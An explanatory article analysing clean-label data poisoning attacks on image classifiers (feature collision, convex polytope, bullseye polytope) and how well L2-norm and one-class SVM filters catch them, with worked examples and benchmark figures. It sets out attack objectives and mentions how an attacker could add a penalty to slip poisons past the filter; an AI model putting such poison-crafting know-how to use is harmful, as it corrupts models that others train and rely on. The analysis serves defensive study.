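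Numerical error in the solver is one possible explanation for the published figure. With such a small ν, the exact solution leaves every image either inside the region or on its boundary. In a feature space with many more dimensions than images, a large share may lie on the boundary, and their computed scores differ from ρ only by the solver's error. By default, scikit-learn stops the solver at a tolerance of 0.001, so some of these images could fall on the wrong side by chance, and a filter that discards every image with a score below ρ would remove them. Removing three or four boundary images per class would be enough to produce the published figure.

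Anecdotal reports from users fit this explanation. In a 2012 forum question, *LibSVM one class classification nu parameter is not a fraction of outliers?*, a user of LIBSVM, the library behind scikit-learn's version, reports a training accuracy of 97.5% with γ = 0.01 and 42.5% with γ = 100. A very narrow kernel puts every example on the boundary, where rounding could reject about half of them. In a scikit-learn discussion reproduced on Lightrun's *Default values for nu and tol in OneClassSVM*, users proposed lowering the default ν from 0.5 to 0.1. A developer closed the proposed change in 2022, saying that the algorithm's stability at smaller values needed more investigation.

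The settings used may also have differed from those reported in the paper. Peri and colleagues describe a control that removed 1% of the data at random in the large-class test, but their results for that control show 10% removed. The reported ν could contain a similar error. Or they might have fitted the one-class SVM to one set of images and applied it to another. The ν-property would then not limit the number removed, because it covers only the examples used for fitting.

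Whatever the cause, nobody can reproduce the small-class result from the published description alone. The result also can't show how a one-class SVM with ν = 0.01 performs on a class of 50 examples, because a filter that followed the mathematics at that setting would have removed no examples.

### Is it hard to find the best points to remove?

The one-class SVM fits a region to all the examples, with penalties for those outside, and treats the ones outside as outliers. A defender might prefer to choose the outliers directly, by setting a maximum number of poisons, z, and searching for the z examples whose removal gives the cleanest separation. Ding, Yang and Huang (2020) proved in *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* that this problem is computationally hard.

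In their formulation, the defender has n points and must keep the n − z that a plane can separate from the origin by the widest margin. They showed that this problem is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for every instance would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

The proof translates 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, into a set of points. Solving the puzzle means determining whether some assignment of true and false to l variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true", requires at least one of its three conditions to hold.

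1. For each variable, the construction includes two opposite points, e and −e. It also includes one extra pair of this kind, so there are l + 1 pairs.
2. No plane can have both points of a pair on one side and the origin on the other. The defender must therefore drop at least one point from every pair. Since z = l + 1, this uses up all the removals.
3. Keeping e stands for "true" and keeping −e for "false", so each permitted choice is an assignment of the variables.
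4. Each clause adds one further point, which the defender has no removals left to drop. The point lies far enough along the kept directions if the assignment satisfies the clause. If it doesn't, the point forces the margin to shrink.

A margin of 1/√(l + 1) is achievable exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could always find the best points to remove could also solve every such puzzle.

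Ding and colleagues also showed that no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme exists unless P = NP, the widely doubted claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Such a scheme would come within any chosen fraction ε of the best margin, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of points and 1/ε. In the proof's construction, the relative difference between the margins for solvable and unsolvable puzzles shrinks in proportion to 1/(l + 1), so the proof doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that always comes within, say, 10% of the best margin.

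The theorem has few direct consequences for the filter that defenders run. Schölkopf and colleagues posed a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly to high accuracy. The filter fails against poisons because of what it optimizes, so more computing time would not fix it.

The theorem also concerns the worst case. Its hard instances are artificial arrangements of points in a space whose dimension grows with the size of the puzzle, and the features of real photographs may be much easier to handle. A computer could try all 2,118,760 ways to remove five images from a class of 50. There are more than 10¹²⁰ ways to remove 50 images from a class of 5,000, which is too many to try, but a defender could still use methods that find good solutions without guaranteeing the best one.

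Even the best solution might not remove the poisons. Better solutions have wider margins, and the points that narrow the margin may be unusual clean images. A poison that lies well within the examples of its class doesn't narrow the margin, so discarding it wouldn't improve the solution.

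## How poisons built in feature space change one prediction

Both filters score an image by where it lies in feature space, so whether they catch a poison depends on where the attacker placed it. The main tests of these filters use three attacks. Feature collision puts every poison as close as possible to the target, convex polytope surrounds the target with poisons, and bullseye polytope centres the poisons on the target.

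### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues introduced feature collision in 2018. The attacker takes a real image b from the poison class, say a ship, and searches for the image x that minimizes

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where t is the target, say a frog. The term ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² is the squared distance between the two images in feature space, so making it small moves the ship's features onto the frog's. The term ‖x − b‖² measures how far the pixels have strayed from the original photograph, and it keeps the poison looking like a ship. The number β sets the balance. A large β gives a more convincing ship whose features stay farther from the target. Some later tests drop the pixel term and set a perturbation budget instead.

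A model trained only on clean data would classify the finished poison as a frog. Once the poison is in the training set with the label "ship", training moves the decision boundary until the poison lies on the ship side. Nothing in the training keeps the target on the frog side, so it tends to end up on the ship side too.

How close the poison has to be to the target depends on where training puts the boundary. Suppose the trained classifier puts the poison on the ship side, at a distance m from the boundary. Every point less than m from the poison is then also on the ship side, so the attack works if the target's features are less than m from the poison.

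In their dog and fish experiment, Shafahi and colleagues stopped adjusting a poison once its features were within 3 units of the target's, the smallest distance between any two training images, or after a fixed number of steps. Retraining on the data with the single poison added rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly in the first pass through the data. The retrained model mislabeled the target with a median confidence of 99.6%. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, but Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate isn't generally possible in transfer learning, because it relied on having more weights than training examples.

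End-to-end training weakens the attack in a different way. When Shafahi and colleagues trained the whole network with a single poison, the boundary hardly moved. Instead, the early layers changed so that the poison's features moved away from the target's and back among those of its own class. To counter this, they used about 50 poisons and blended a faint copy of the target into each one, and the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time.

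Zhu and colleagues point out two further weaknesses. Matching a feature vector entry by entry means each poison must satisfy hundreds or thousands of conditions, and optimizing for them often leaves traces of the target in the image. In one of their examples, the outline of a fish shows through photographs of hooks, where a human reviewer might notice it. The attack also tends to fail on extractors that the attacker hasn't seen.

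### Convex polytope

Zhu and colleagues therefore loosened the requirement. No single poison has to match the target, as long as some weighted average of the poisons does. For one extractor and k poisons, the attacker minimizes

‖φ(t) − (c₁φ(x₁) + … + c_kφ(x_k))‖²

over both the poisons and the weights. The weights cⱼ can't be negative and must add up to 1, and each poison must stay within the perturbation budget. The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the poisons. For two points, it is the line segment between them, and for three, it is the triangle with those corners. When the attacker uses several substitute extractors, the weights may differ from one to the next.

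The attack rests on a short proof. Let L(u) be the amount by which the ship score of a feature vector u exceeds its score for some other class i:

L(u) = (w_ship − wᵢ) · u + b_ship − bᵢ.

Suppose that the classifier labels every poison "ship", so that L(φ(xⱼ)) is positive for each of them, and that the target lies in their convex hull. Because the weights add up to 1, the constant b_ship − bᵢ can be shared out among the terms, which gives

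L(φ(t)) = c₁L(φ(x₁)) + … + c_kL(φ(x_k)).

No weight is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is positive. The same argument applies to every other class, so the classifier must label the target "ship" as well.

If the target lies outside the convex hull of the poisons, some linear classifier labels all the poisons "ship" and the target "frog". One such classifier has as its boundary the plane halfway between the target and the nearest point of the hull, perpendicular to the line that joins them. Training may not produce such a classifier, though, so an attack can still succeed when the target is slightly outside the hull.

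Zhu and colleagues compared the feature collision and convex polytope attacks using five poisons, 50 target frogs and 18 substitute models. Feature collision succeeded on no more than half the targets for any of the eight victim networks. Convex polytope succeeded on about half or more for most of them.

### An example in two dimensions

In a small invented example, three clean ships lie at (0, 0), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2), and three clean frogs lie at (8, 0), (10, 2) and (10, −2). The target is another frog, at (6, 0). The classifier is a linear support vector machine, which picks the straight boundary with the widest gap on either side.

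| Poisons added, labelled "ship" | Distance from the target | Boundary after training | Label of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | x = 4 | frog |
| (6, 0) | 0 | x = 7 | ship |
| (6, 3) | 3 | y = x − 5.5 | frog |
| (6, 6) | 6 | y = x − 4 | frog |
| (6, 6) and (6, −6) | 6 each | x = 7 | ship |

All six clean images keep their labels in every row. With no poisons, the boundary runs halfway between the ship at (0, 0) and the frog at (8, 0). A perfect collision at (6, 0) moves the boundary to x = 7, past the target.

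A poison at (6, 3) is three units from the target and fails, because the classifier fits it by tilting the boundary to pass between the two. A poison at (6, 6) or (6, −6) fails the same way on its own. Used together, those two succeed, although each is twice as far from the target as the poison at (6, 3). The target is midway between them, and a straight line can't put both poisons on the ship side and leave their midpoint on the frog side.

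Zhu and colleagues drew a similar picture, in which two poisons are closer to the target than any other training point, yet the classifier still classifies the target correctly. Poisons therefore don't need to be near the target to change its prediction, and being near it is not always enough.

In the successful rows, only points between x = 4 and x = 7 change their label. The target is the only clean image in that range, so a test of overall accuracy would show nothing wrong.

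A filter would easily detect the poisons at (6, 6) and (6, −6) in this example, because they are 7.4 units from the centroid of the poisoned ship class and no clean ship is more than 4.2 units from it. Real feature spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and clean images scatter in all of them, which makes such a displacement much harder to detect.

### When the guarantee fails

The proof needs the target to lie in the hull in the victim's feature space, but the attacker may only be able to arrange this for other extractors. Write φ′ for the victim's extractor and keep the weights that the attacker found. The weighted average of the poisons now misses the target by some vector r:

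r = φ′(t) − (c₁φ′(x₁) + … + c_kφ′(x_k)).

The ship's lead at the target becomes

L(φ′(t)) = c₁L(φ′(x₁)) + … + c_kL(φ′(x_k)) + (w_ship − wᵢ) · r.

The last term can be negative. If it outweighs the average lead of the poisons, the target keeps its true label.

The guarantee also holds only if the trained classifier labels the poisons as intended. If some of them remain on the frog side after training, their leads are negative and lower the sum. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the victim's classifier fits the whole fine-tuning set, but in later tests victims' classifiers often didn't.

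### Bullseye polytope

Aghakhani and colleagues noticed that the convex polytope attack has no reason to continue once the target is just inside the hull. The target therefore tends to end up near the surface, where a small change in the feature space can carry it out again. Their attack fixes all the weights at 1/k and minimizes

‖φ(t) − (1/k)(φ(x₁) + … + φ(x_k))‖²,

so the mean of the poisons should land on the target.

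A simplified calculation shows one benefit of equal weights when the extractor is unknown. Suppose the weighted average matches the target exactly in the attacker's extractor, and that the victim's extractor shifts the target and each poison by independent random errors of typical length σ. The miss r then has a typical length of

σ√(1 + c₁² + … + c_k²).

The sum of squared weights is smallest when the weights are equal. The typical miss is 1.41σ with a single poison, 1.10σ with five equally weighted poisons, and 1.18σ with five poisons if one has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each. Uneven weights also make the attack depend heavily on one poison, so it is weakened more if the classifier doesn't fit that poison. Real errors aren't independent, since networks trained on similar data tend to distort images in similar ways, but the calculation suggests that centring should help moderately.

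Aghakhani and colleagues found broadly similar results. They tried nine sets of fixed but uneven weights, and the more even sets generally did better, especially on architectures the attacker hadn't used. With a frozen extractor, a version of bullseye polytope succeeded about 7 percentage points more often than convex polytope, averaged over eight victim networks. In end-to-end training, the difference was about 27 points. But when the attacker's substitute models and the victim's extractor had no training images in common, centring hardly helped, and both attacks succeeded on only 20% to 25% of targets.

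Centring also makes the attack much faster to compute, because the attacker no longer has to search for the weights. In a shortened run with ten poisons, bullseye polytope took seven minutes and convex polytope about ten hours. An attacker who wants to swamp a filter with more poisons therefore needs little extra computing time.

The same experiments show how often victims fail to fit the poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues varied the number of poisons among the 50 ships of the fine-tuning set, with these results:

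| Poisons | Share of poisons that the victim labels "ship" | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 28% |
| 5 | 84% | 43% |
| 7 | 87% | 50% |
| 10 | 89% | 58% |

When the attack failed, it was mainly because clean frogs lay very close to the target in the victim's feature space. These frogs keep the target, and often a few of the poisons, on the frog side of the decision boundary. Adding poisons helps because they are then more likely to outnumber the nearby frogs.

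With a perturbation budget of 1% of the brightness range, the victim models labelled 96% of the poisons "ship", but the attack succeeded only 4.5% of the time, probably because the poisons were still close to their own class in feature space. Success rose to 40% at a budget of 5% and stayed near that level even at 30%.

For a defender, the attacks differ most importantly in how they spread the poisons. Unlike feature collision, convex polytope and bullseye polytope constrain only a weighted average of the poisons in feature space, so the individual poisons can lie far apart. Peri and colleagues note that convex polytope poisons do not always form easily identifiable clusters. A filter that scores images one at a time also cannot detect that the average of five scattered ships coincides with a frog.

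### How strong the attacks are on a common benchmark

The original papers tested their attacks under different conditions, so their success rates aren't comparable. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated the original set-ups, then changed one condition at a time. In the recreated set-ups, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and convex polytope 88%.

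The results were fragile, particularly for feature collision. Its success rate fell to 7% when the perturbation budget was reduced to 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and to 4% when the victim used ResNet-18, a standard network, instead of the small one in the original paper. Convex polytope still succeeded 80% of the time with the smaller budget. When the target photograph was mirrored at test time, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time and convex polytope 40%, so an attacker who doesn't know the exact target image is much less likely to succeed.

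Schwarzschild and colleagues then set up a common test. They pretrained an extractor on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and froze it. The victim trains a linear classifier on 2,500 images from CIFAR-10, 250 per class. Of the 2,500 images, 25 are poisons with a budget of 8 out of 255. Each attack gets 100 trials with randomly chosen targets and classes. The attacker knows one extractor, a ResNet-18. The victim uses either that extractor or one of two others with different architectures. A second version uses 250 poisons and TinyImageNet, a dataset with more classes.

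| Attack | CIFAR-10, known extractor | CIFAR-10, unseen extractors | TinyImageNet, known extractor | TinyImageNet, unseen extractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

These results are from 2020 and 2021. With 100 trials, the standard error on the CIFAR-10 figures for a known extractor is about 4 or 5 percentage points. The exact rates for feature collision and convex polytope are also uncertain, because an appendix to the paper lists lower ones, 16% and 24%. Bullseye polytope's lead is far too large for sampling error or this discrepancy to explain.

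That lead nearly disappears on unseen extractors. When Aghakhani and colleagues extended the CIFAR-10 test to a ResNet-18 with different trained weights, bullseye polytope succeeded in only 10% of trials, so knowing the architecture helped little without the weights.

The success rates were low partly because the attacker had only one network to work with. In Zhu and colleagues' earlier tests, the attacker had 18 substitute models, trained on the same images as the victim's extractor. When Schwarzschild and colleagues let the attacker craft 50 poisons against several architectures at once, success on unseen extractors rose to about 20% for both feature collision and convex polytope. With 250 poisons, it rose to 69% for feature collision and 37% for convex polytope.

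Few attackers could place that many poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran an image search for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and found that no single source supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results, and most supplied far fewer. They consider even 25 poisons in a class of 250 a large number in practice.

Success also depends on which target the attacker picks. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) compares the targets of successful and failed attacks on CIFAR-10 in transfer learning. When feature collision succeeded, the clean model had assigned the target an average probability of 14% for the poison class, compared with 1% when it failed. For bullseye polytope, the averages were 4% and 0.1%. An attacker with many possible targets can therefore pick one already near the decision boundary and succeed more often than in the benchmark, which draws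 targets at random.

The figures for a known feature extractor matter most when a developer builds on a public model. Shafahi and colleagues observe that developers often use standard networks pretrained on standard datasets as feature extractors, and an attacker can download the same weights. The bullseye polytope attack remains strong under that condition in newer tests. In 2026, Han and colleagues reported that it succeeded 95% to 100% of the time when no defense was used.

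## What the two filters caught and missed in tests

All of those success rates are for models trained without a filter. The main test of the filters against such attacks first appeared in *Strong Baseline Defenses Against Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2019). A revised version, with a new title and Peri as lead author, came out at a computer vision workshop in 2020.

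The first version gives attack success rates, and the revision gives the same results as defence success rates, which are 100% minus the attack rates. Most of the material added in the revision is about another defence, Deep k-NN, which compares each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours. Deep k-NN stopped every attack in both tests.

### Two attacks on CIFAR-10

Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the feature collision and convex polytope attacks and confirmed that the attacks succeeded as often as in the original papers. They then kept only those that had worked on an undefended model.

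In the feature collision test, the victim was a small modified AlexNet, pretrained and then trained end to end for ten passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. For each attack, Gupta and colleagues made 50 poisons with the blending method that Shafahi and colleagues had used for end-to-end training. The results cover 16 attacks, or 800 poisons.

The convex polytope test used a frozen feature extractor, a fine-tuning set of 500 images and five poisons per attack. The attacker had crafted the poisons on six of the eight victim architectures, with different trained weights, and had not used the other two. The results cover 510 poisons, or 102 sets of five. Zhu and colleagues' original experiment had only 50 targets, so 102 is probably the number of successful pairings of a target with a network, and the same poisons may be counted several times.

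As a control, Gupta and colleagues also removed images at random.

| Attack | Filter | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Defence success rate | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | L2-norm | 395 of 800 (49%) | 1.0% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Feature collision | One-class SVM | 168 of 800 (21%) | 1.0% | 37.5% | 74.5% |
| Feature collision | Random removal | 84 of 800 (11%) | 10.0% | 12.5% | 74.5% |
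| Convex polytope | L2-norm | 509 of 510 (99.8%) | 9.1% | 99.0% | 93.4% |
| Convex polytope | One-class SVM | 114 of 510 (22%) | 7.1% | 29.9% | 91.7% |
| Convex polytope | Random removal | 47 of 510 (9%) | 10.0% | 33.2% | 91.3% |

### Feature collision in classes of 5,000

Gupta and colleagues set the L2-norm filter to remove 1% of each class, which they describe as the proportion of the training data that were poisons. But the 50 poisons were 1% of the poisoned class and only 0.1% of the 50,000 training images. The filter could therefore remove exactly as many images from the poisoned class as there were poisons in it, a number a real defender would not know.

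Even with this advantage, only 395 of the 800 images the filter removed from the poisoned classes over the 16 attacks were poisons. The other 405 were clean. The removal fraction was high enough to catch every poison, so the filter missed some because of how it ranked the images.

The poisons it found were nevertheless far from typical. On average, about 25 of the roughly 4,950 clean images in the class, or 0.5%, scored high enough to be removed. If the 16 attacks were alike, about half of the poisons were farther from the centroid than 99.5% of the clean images. The other 0.5% still made up half of the removals because the class is so large.

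The filter may have found nearly all the poisons in half of the attacks and almost none in the others, which would give the same totals. That would also fit the defence success rate, since the filter protected eight of the 16 targets. Gupta and colleagues don't give counts for individual attacks, so it isn't possible to tell whether this happened.

The paper gives two removal rates for its random control, 1% in the text and 10% in the results. The 10% figure must be right, because the control caught 84 of the 800 poisons, and removing 1% at random would have caught about eight. The control therefore discarded ten times as much data as either filter, so its result needs to be corrected before comparing it with theirs. The L2-norm filter found almost 50 times as many poisons as random removal would have found at the same rate, and the one-class SVM found 21 times as many.

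The one-class SVM had some ability to detect the poisons, but it left about 40 of the 50 in place in an average attack, and 10 of the 16 targets still received the attacker's label.

The defence success rates are imprecise because they come from only 16 attacks. The 95% confidence interval for eight successes out of 16 is about 25% to 75%. The L2-norm filter protected two more targets than the one-class SVM, which could easily be chance, but the gap in poison recall is large.

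Test accuracy was nearly the same in all three rows, even after random removal discarded a tenth of the data. A defender with a dataset of this size could probably have removed a much larger fraction without losing much accuracy. Gupta and colleagues report the L2-norm filter only at 1% removal, so their results don't show how many of the remaining poisons removing more data would have caught.

### Convex polytope in classes of 50

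Gupta and colleagues don't state what fraction of images the L2-norm filter removed in the convex polytope test, but the published figures imply 10%. That would remove five images from each class of 50. If all five images removed from the ship class are poisons, the filter removes only 45 clean images, five from each of the other nine classes. That is 9.1% of the 495 clean images, which matches the reported figure.

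The filter again removed exactly as many examples from the poisoned class as there were poisons, and this time almost all the examples it removed were poisons. In nearly every set, all five poisons lay farther from the ship centroid than any of the 45 clean ships.

This is a little surprising, because the convex polytope attack of Zhu and colleagues lets individual poisons stay farther from the target than feature collision does. But neither attack optimizes poisons to stay near the rest of their own class. When Gupta and colleagues plotted five convex polytope poisons in the feature space of a ResNet-18, the poisons were away from the other ships and surrounded the target in the other class's cluster.

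In the same plot for a network trained to resist small changes in pixels, the poisons stayed among the ships, and the attack failed. This training is a defence in its own right, but it lowered test accuracy to 79.8%, compared with more than 92% for the same architecture under the other defences.

The clean images that the L2-norm filter discarded seem to have been less useful for training than average. Removing about as many images at random left accuracy 2.1 percentage points lower than using the filter. Images far from their class centroid may contribute little to a linear classifier on frozen features, or may even make it less accurate. The published results don't include the accuracy of an undefended model, so they don't show whether the filter reduced accuracy.

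### Why removing more poisons protected fewer targets

The one-class SVM removed 114 convex polytope poisons and random removal only 47, but random removal stopped slightly more attacks, 33.2% against 29.9%. With about 100 attacks, each rate has a standard error of between 4 and 5 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. Random removal's success is harder to explain, because it stopped a third of the attacks while removing, on average, fewer than 0.5 poisons per attack.

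In later tests by Aghakhani and colleagues, removing one of five convex polytope poisons cut the attack success rate from 37.25% to 30.25%, a relative drop of about a fifth. At that rate, losing half a poison on average should stop about a tenth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

The rest probably arises because Gupta and colleagues kept only attacks that had already succeeded once. Training is partly random, so an attack that barely worked the first time may fail when the victim retrains, even with every poison still in place. Removing a tenth of the clean images adds more variation. Aghakhani and colleagues counted every target, including those on which the undefended attack had failed, so in their tests retraining could turn failures into successes as well as the reverse.

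Gupta and colleagues do not report retraining on the unfiltered data, which would have measured this effect directly. The nearest substitute is random removal, and the one-class SVM did no better. The convex polytope test therefore gives no evidence that the one-class SVM protected any targets, even though the filter found three times as many poisons as random removal would have found if it had discarded the same amount of clean data.

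The results for individual networks were similar. The one-class SVM removed 31% of the poisons on DenseNet121 and 24% on ResNet-18, the two architectures the attacker had not used, compared with 22% overall. Gupta and colleagues were surprised that the rates on these two networks were not higher.

### Bullseye polytope and the removal fraction

Gupta and colleagues' convex polytope test shows how the L2-norm filter performs when its removal fraction happens to match the number of poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues varied both. They ran shortened versions of bullseye polytope and convex polytope against 50 target frogs and eight victim networks, which makes 400 trials for each setting. The fine-tuning set again had 50 images per class, and the extractor was frozen. For bullseye polytope, the averages were:

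| Removal fraction | Images removed per class | Poisons removed, of 5 | Attack success, 5 poisons | Poisons removed, of 10 | Attack success, 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – | 42.5% | – | 57.75% |
| 4% | 2 | 2.00 | 30.5% | 2.00 | 53.25% |
| 8% | 4 | 3.99 | 4.75% | 4.00 | 43.5% |
| 10% | 5 | 4.96 | 0.25% | 5.00 | 37.5% |
| 12% | 6 | 4.99 | 0% | 6.00 | 32.5% |
| 16% | 8 | 5.00 | 0% | 8.00 | 11.75% |
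| 18% | 9 | 5.00 | 0% | 8.99 | 3.0% |
| 20% | 10 | 5.00 | 0.5% | 9.93 | 0.25% |

Nearly every image the filter removed from the ship class was a poison until none were left, so the removal fraction determined how many poisons survived. At a removal fraction of 10%, the filter discarded five images from the class. When there were ten poisons, all five discarded images were poisons, but the other five poisons stayed in the data and the attack still succeeded 37.5% of the time.

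The same was true of convex polytope. With five poisons and a fraction of 10%, the filter removed an average of 4.93 poisons, close to what Gupta and colleagues found.

The attack with five poisons effectively ended at a removal fraction of 10%, and the attack with ten at between 18% and 20%. The tiny rates that remain are probably ordinary errors. In the last row, for example, the model still labeled the target "ship" in two of 400 trials even though the filter had removed all five poisons.

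A defender who didn't know the number of poisons would have done much worse than the 99% defence success rate in Gupta and colleagues' test. If the defender had removed 5% of each class, as Koh and colleagues did, that would have rounded down to two images in a class of 50 (the 4% row). Three of five bullseye polytope poisons would have survived, and the attack would have succeeded 30.5% of the time, compared with 19% for convex polytope. Against ten bullseye polytope poisons, the filter would have made almost no difference.

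A defender who removed 20% of the images as a precaution would lose 100 of the 500. Aghakhani and colleagues warn that such heavy pruning lowers the model's performance, but they don't report test accuracy alongside the filter results, so the size of the drop is unclear.

### How strong the surviving poisons are

The earlier results for bullseye polytope with fewer poisons and no filter make it possible to compare an attack that has lost some of its poisons with one that never had them:

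| Poisons in the training data | Attack success when crafted as a set of this size, no filter | Attack success when left over from a set of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 42.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 28.0% | 22.25% |

The values in the two columns are close. The comparison isn't exact because the filter also removed clean images, but it suggests that how well bullseye polytope works depends mainly on how many poisons are left. Removing some poisons doesn't stop the attack, even though the mean of the remaining ones may no longer coincide with the target. Removing half of the ten poisons lowered the attack success rate by only about a third.

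The filter weakened convex polytope more than bullseye polytope, although it removed the same number of poisons from both. With three of its five poisons left, convex polytope succeeded at about half its undefended rate, while bullseye polytope still succeeded at more than 70% of its undefended rate. The difference therefore came from how effective the remaining poisons were.

A likely reason is how the two attacks weight their poisons. Bullseye polytope gives every poison the same weight, but Aghakhani and colleagues observed that convex polytope gives more weight to the poisons closer to the target. Those have probably moved farthest from the ships, and the L2-norm filter removes the farthest images first, so it would tend to remove the poisons that convex polytope depends on most.

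### Twenty-five poisons

When Aghakhani and colleagues raised the number of poisons to 25, the L2-norm filter almost stopped working. Removing 40% of the dataset lowered the bullseye polytope attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%.

This time, a removal fraction that was too small can't fully explain the result. Removing 40% of a class of 50 takes out 20 images. If the ranking had been as good as the earlier one, all 20 would have been poisons, and only five poisons would have remained. In the other tests, five surviving poisons succeeded about 40% of the time. The 70% success rate here suggests that far more than five survived, so the ranking had probably failed. This is to be expected when half of the class is poisoned and the centroid lies midway between the poisons and the clean images.

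Another reason, according to Aghakhani and colleagues, is that the remaining poisons play a larger part in training as the filter removes more clean images. Both effects could contribute.

An attacker would have to supply half of the ship pictures to achieve this, which would be hard in most settings but less so when a class has only 50 images.

### Conditions that may have helped the L2-norm filter

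The near-perfect ranking came from an unusually easy setting. In the tests of convex polytope and bullseye polytope, the victim's feature extractor had already been trained on thousands of images from each of the ten classes in the fine-tuning set. Such an extractor places the features of clean ship images close together, so a poison whose features fall outside that group is easy to spot.

Developers usually use transfer learning for a new task with new classes. An extractor not trained on those classes may place their images farther apart, which would give clean outliers higher scores and hide more of the poisons. The CIFAR-10 benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues is closer to this situation, but Aghakhani and colleagues didn't run a filter on it.

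The choice of classes may matter too. Aghakhani and colleagues tested the filter only on ships and frogs, which look very different. They ran a version of the attack itself on all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and it worked best when the poisons were cats and the target was a dog, succeeding in 31 of 40 trials. Cats and dogs are probably closer together in feature space than ships and frogs. If so, a cat poison would not have to move as far from its own class, and the L2-norm filter might rank it as less of an outlier than some clean cats.

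The attackers in these experiments also didn't try to evade the filters. Aghakhani and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about the defence, and they say that an attacker who accounted for it when crafting the poisons could do more damage. A simple way to do this would be to add a term to the attack's objective that penalises the poisons' distance from the centroid. Their results don't show how much such a penalty would weaken the attack.

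Very few later studies appear to have tested either filter on these attacks. Aghakhani and colleagues tested only the L2-norm filter and Deep k-NN, because those two had generally done best in the earlier comparison. Evidence about the one-class SVM in this role therefore seems to come from Gupta and colleagues' two experiments, and in the second, the filter removed images that its stated setting should have kept.

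Another researcher could fill part of this gap with fairly little work. The code for *Deep KNN Defense Against Clean Label Poisoning Attacks* works with ready-made convex polytope poisons and pretrained networks. The researcher could fit a one-class SVM to the same data with ν at 0.1 or more, which would allow it to remove all five poisons from a class of 50.

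## Why a typical-looking poison can move the decision boundary

Both filters left some poisons in place in those tests. A poison that passes a filter can still change the target's label. The filter scores how far an image's features lie from the rest of its class, without using the target's position, while a linear classifier responds to where the features lie relative to the boundary.

### The influence of one example on one prediction

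Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how much a single training example affects a single prediction without retraining the model. Suppose that an example z counts slightly more in the training loss, by an amount h. The weights that minimize the loss then move a little, and the loss on the target t changes with them. For small h, the change per unit of h is

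influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on z changes with each weight, and ∇L(t) does the same for the target t. The Hessian matrix H describes how sharply the average training loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. Adding one example to a training set of n corresponds to h = 1/n and changes the target's loss by about influence/n.

The formula is easier to read for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. Let u and u_t be the feature vectors of the training example and the target, with labels y and y_t equal to +1 for ships and −1 for frogs. Let p and p_t be the probabilities that the model gives to the wrong label for each. Then

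influence = −y_t y · p_t · p · (u_tᵀ H⁻¹ u).

For a poison labelled "ship" and a frog target, −y_t y equals +1, so the poison raises the target's loss whenever the last factor is positive. The factor p is large when the model fits the poison badly, such as when the poison's features resemble a frog's. The factor p_t is large when the model already classifies the target with low confidence. The expression doesn't include the poison's distance from the ship centroid.

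In an invented example with two features and no offset, the weights are (1, 0), the ship centroid is at (3, 0) and H is diagonal with entries 0.5 and 0.05. The target is a frog at (−1, 2). Three ships all lie 3 units from their centroid:

| Ship | Distance from the centroid | Probability of the wrong label | Influence on the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 4.7% | +1.45 |
| (3, −3) | 3 | 4.7% | −1.61 |
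| (6, 0) | 3 | 0.2% | −0.01 |

The L2-norm filter gives all three ships the same score, even though one pushes the target towards "ship", one pushes it towards "frog" and the third does almost nothing. If the target were a frog at (−1, −2), the first two ships would swap effects. A training image's influence depends on the target, so no score that ignores the target can rank training images by influence.

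The inverse matrix H⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions in which the training data vary little. Tilting the boundary in such a direction hardly affects the other training examples, so they do little to keep it in place. In the example, the second feature gets ten times the weight of the first. Distance from the centroid does almost the opposite, because the directions with the most variation contribute most to it. A poison can therefore have a large influence through a direction that adds little to the filter's score.

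Koh and Liang checked the formula on handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effect on one test image, removed each in turn, and retrained a logistic regression each time. The actual changes in loss closely matched the predictions. They also found that many of the images that made a "7" harder to recognize were correctly labelled sevens, although judging by pixel similarity would have marked them as helpful.

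The formula assumes a convex loss, so it suits a linear classifier on frozen features better than end-to-end training. It is also a first-order estimate, which makes it less reliable for a change as large as overturning a prediction. As training fits a poison, p falls and each further copy has less effect.

### Distance in many dimensions

Suppose the features of ships scatter evenly around their centroid in 512 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The squared distance of a clean ship from the centroid is then a sum of 512 terms that average 1, so its mean is 512, and its standard deviation is √(2 × 512) = 32. The distance is therefore about 22.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

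If an attacker shifts a ship by 5 units in one direction, it moves five standard deviations along that direction, farther than almost any clean ship would lie. But the shift adds only 25 to a squared distance of about 512, so the distance rises from about 22.6 to about 23.2. This increase is smaller than the ordinary variation between clean ships.

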